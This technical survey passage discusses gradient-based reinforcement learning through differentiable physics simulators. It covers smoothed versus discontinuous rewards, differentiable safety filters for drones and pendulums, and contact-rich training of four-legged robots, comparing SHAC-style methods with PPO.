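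In one experiment, simulated robots had to stay above a safe height, speed up and then stop. When the yes-or-no conditions for these tasks were softened, the pathwise methods SHAC and AHAC learned good policies for Hopper within 20 million steps, compared with 100 million for PPO. With the original conditions, SHAC and AHAC did much worse on every task and learned no reasonable policy for Ant or the two-legged Cheetah. PPO and soft actor-critic, which don't use the simulator's derivatives, each performed equally well with both versions.

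This is unusually direct evidence about jumps, because only the smoothness of the conditions changed. But the conditions defined a reward, so the experiment doesn't show how the same error would affect a multiplier.

### Rewards that are only partly differentiable

Designers sometimes smooth most of an objective but leave one discontinuous term. In *ABPT*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a drone race whose reward combined the distance to the next gate with a fixed bonus for passing through it. The bonus, like a collision flag, has zero slope, so the pathwise gradient includes only the distance term.

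Differentiating through the whole flight gave the worst result of any method in the race. SHAC did somewhat better because its critic predicts later bonuses, but well behind PPO, which the jump in reward doesn't affect. In a landing task, a similar bonus for success did little harm to the gradient because the smooth part of the reward already led the drone to the right place. The damage from a missing gradient term therefore depends on whether the remaining terms point in a similar direction.

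Li and colleagues corrected the gradient by averaging it, in equal parts, with the slope of a critic trained on the full reward, so even a perfect critic would restore only about half of the missing term. Their method still earned the highest reward on all four of their tasks, including the race. The method also encouraged varied actions and restarted runs from states visited earlier, so the correction may not fully explain these results. They flew trained policies on a real drone in hovering and landing trials.

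### Filters that correct unsafe actions

A safety filter sits between the policy and the robot and replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. If the filter is differentiable, the policy can be trained with gradients that pass through it. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) combined such filters with SHAC. Its filters guarantee safety as long as the set of safe actions is correct, so an inaccurate gradient lowers reward or slows training but does not make the robot unsafe.

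The simplest filter replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If torques up to 1 are safe and the policy outputs 1.4, the filter applies 1. It would also apply 1 if the policy output 1.39, so the gradient of the applied torque with respect to the policy's output is zero. This zero is correct, unlike the zero pathwise gradient of a collision flag, because a small change in the output has no effect. But it can't guide the policy back to safe actions. With several motors, the gradient is zero only in the direction of the correction.

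Walter and colleagues tried several remedies. One adds a penalty on the squared size of the correction, which produces a gradient towards the safe set. Another uses a different filter, the ray mask, which shrinks every action towards the centre of the safe set, so the gradient becomes smaller without vanishing. A third uses the ray mask but ignores it when computing the gradient, which can push the policy in the wrong direction if the most rewarding action is unsafe. The table shows how many of ten training attempts failed to converge on each task.

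| Filter | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Home energy system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nearest safe action | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearest safe action, with penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ray mask | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ray mask, ignored in the gradient | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The counts are too small to rank the filters, but the filters also affected returns. On the quadrotor, the nearest-action filter lowered the average return from −157 to −333, and adding the penalty brought it back to about the level of unfiltered training. On the energy system, which was very noisy, PPO did far better than SHAC with the nearest-action filter but far worse with the ray mask. The filters' extra computation also slowed training. On the pendulum, SHAC took about 5 times as long with the nearest-action filter and 10 times as long with the ray mask.

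A gradient error is more dangerous when the filter uses the gradient to choose its correction. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a four-legged robot would stay upright for the next 25 time steps, or half a second. When the predicted safety is too low, the filter changes the action in the direction that raises predicted safety fastest.

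A safety filter can find the direction in which to adjust an action by differentiating through the simulator and then through the critic. If the robot's actual dynamics differ from the simulator's, that gradient is biased and the filter may adjust the action in the wrong direction. Ju and colleagues therefore preferred a critic that takes the action as an input and learns its effect from recorded runs, although such a critic can also have errors.

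The policy was trained with PPO, and the filter's derivative was used only in an extra term that trained the policy to need fewer corrections. In simulation, the robot stayed upright under noise and pushes more often than with ordinary PPO or with PPO and a filter that looked one step ahead. Looking 50 steps ahead tended to work less well than looking 25 steps ahead, because the critic was harder to train and became too cautious.

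### Legged robots trained through contact

Unlike the drone, a walking robot can't avoid contact. In *DiffContact*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a 45-kilogram four-legged robot by differentiating through simulated footsteps. The exact derivative is calculated as if each foot will keep doing what it is doing now, so for a planted foot it contains no information about the benefit of lifting or sliding it.

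Kim and colleagues kept hard contact in the simulated motion but softened the contact and friction conditions when computing the derivative, much as Paulus and colleagues did. When the robot had to find its own way of walking, it fell in nearly every test run if trained with the exact derivative. Softening only the condition for lifting a foot gave the same result. The robot learned to walk when friction was softened as well, so the deliberately inexact gradient was more useful than the exact one.

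The policy for trotting took 108 seconds and 100,000 simulated steps to train. On the physical robot, it crossed scattered debris and recovered from pushes in 14 trials. Another trotting policy kept its balance on a surface more slippery than any in its training. PPO needed about 100 times as many steps to learn to trot in the same simulator, but with enough data its policies followed speed commands about as well.

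In *Open-DiffLoco*, Opat (2026) used SHAC to train a smaller robot, the Unitree Go2. On hardware, the robot's typical speed error was below 0.2 metres per second, and it withstood sideways pushes. Opat left out the usual rewards for lifting the feet in a set pattern because they rely on step functions, which have no useful gradient. PPO did not learn a comparable gait with the remaining rewards. Opat did not measure the bias that contact introduces, but concludes that it is small in this task and that the lower variance outweighs it.

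Neither robot was trained under a safety limit. In Kim and colleagues' training, a fall could end the run, but the gradient did not include how an action changed the chance of a fall. The policy learned to stay upright from smooth penalties on the body's height and tilt.
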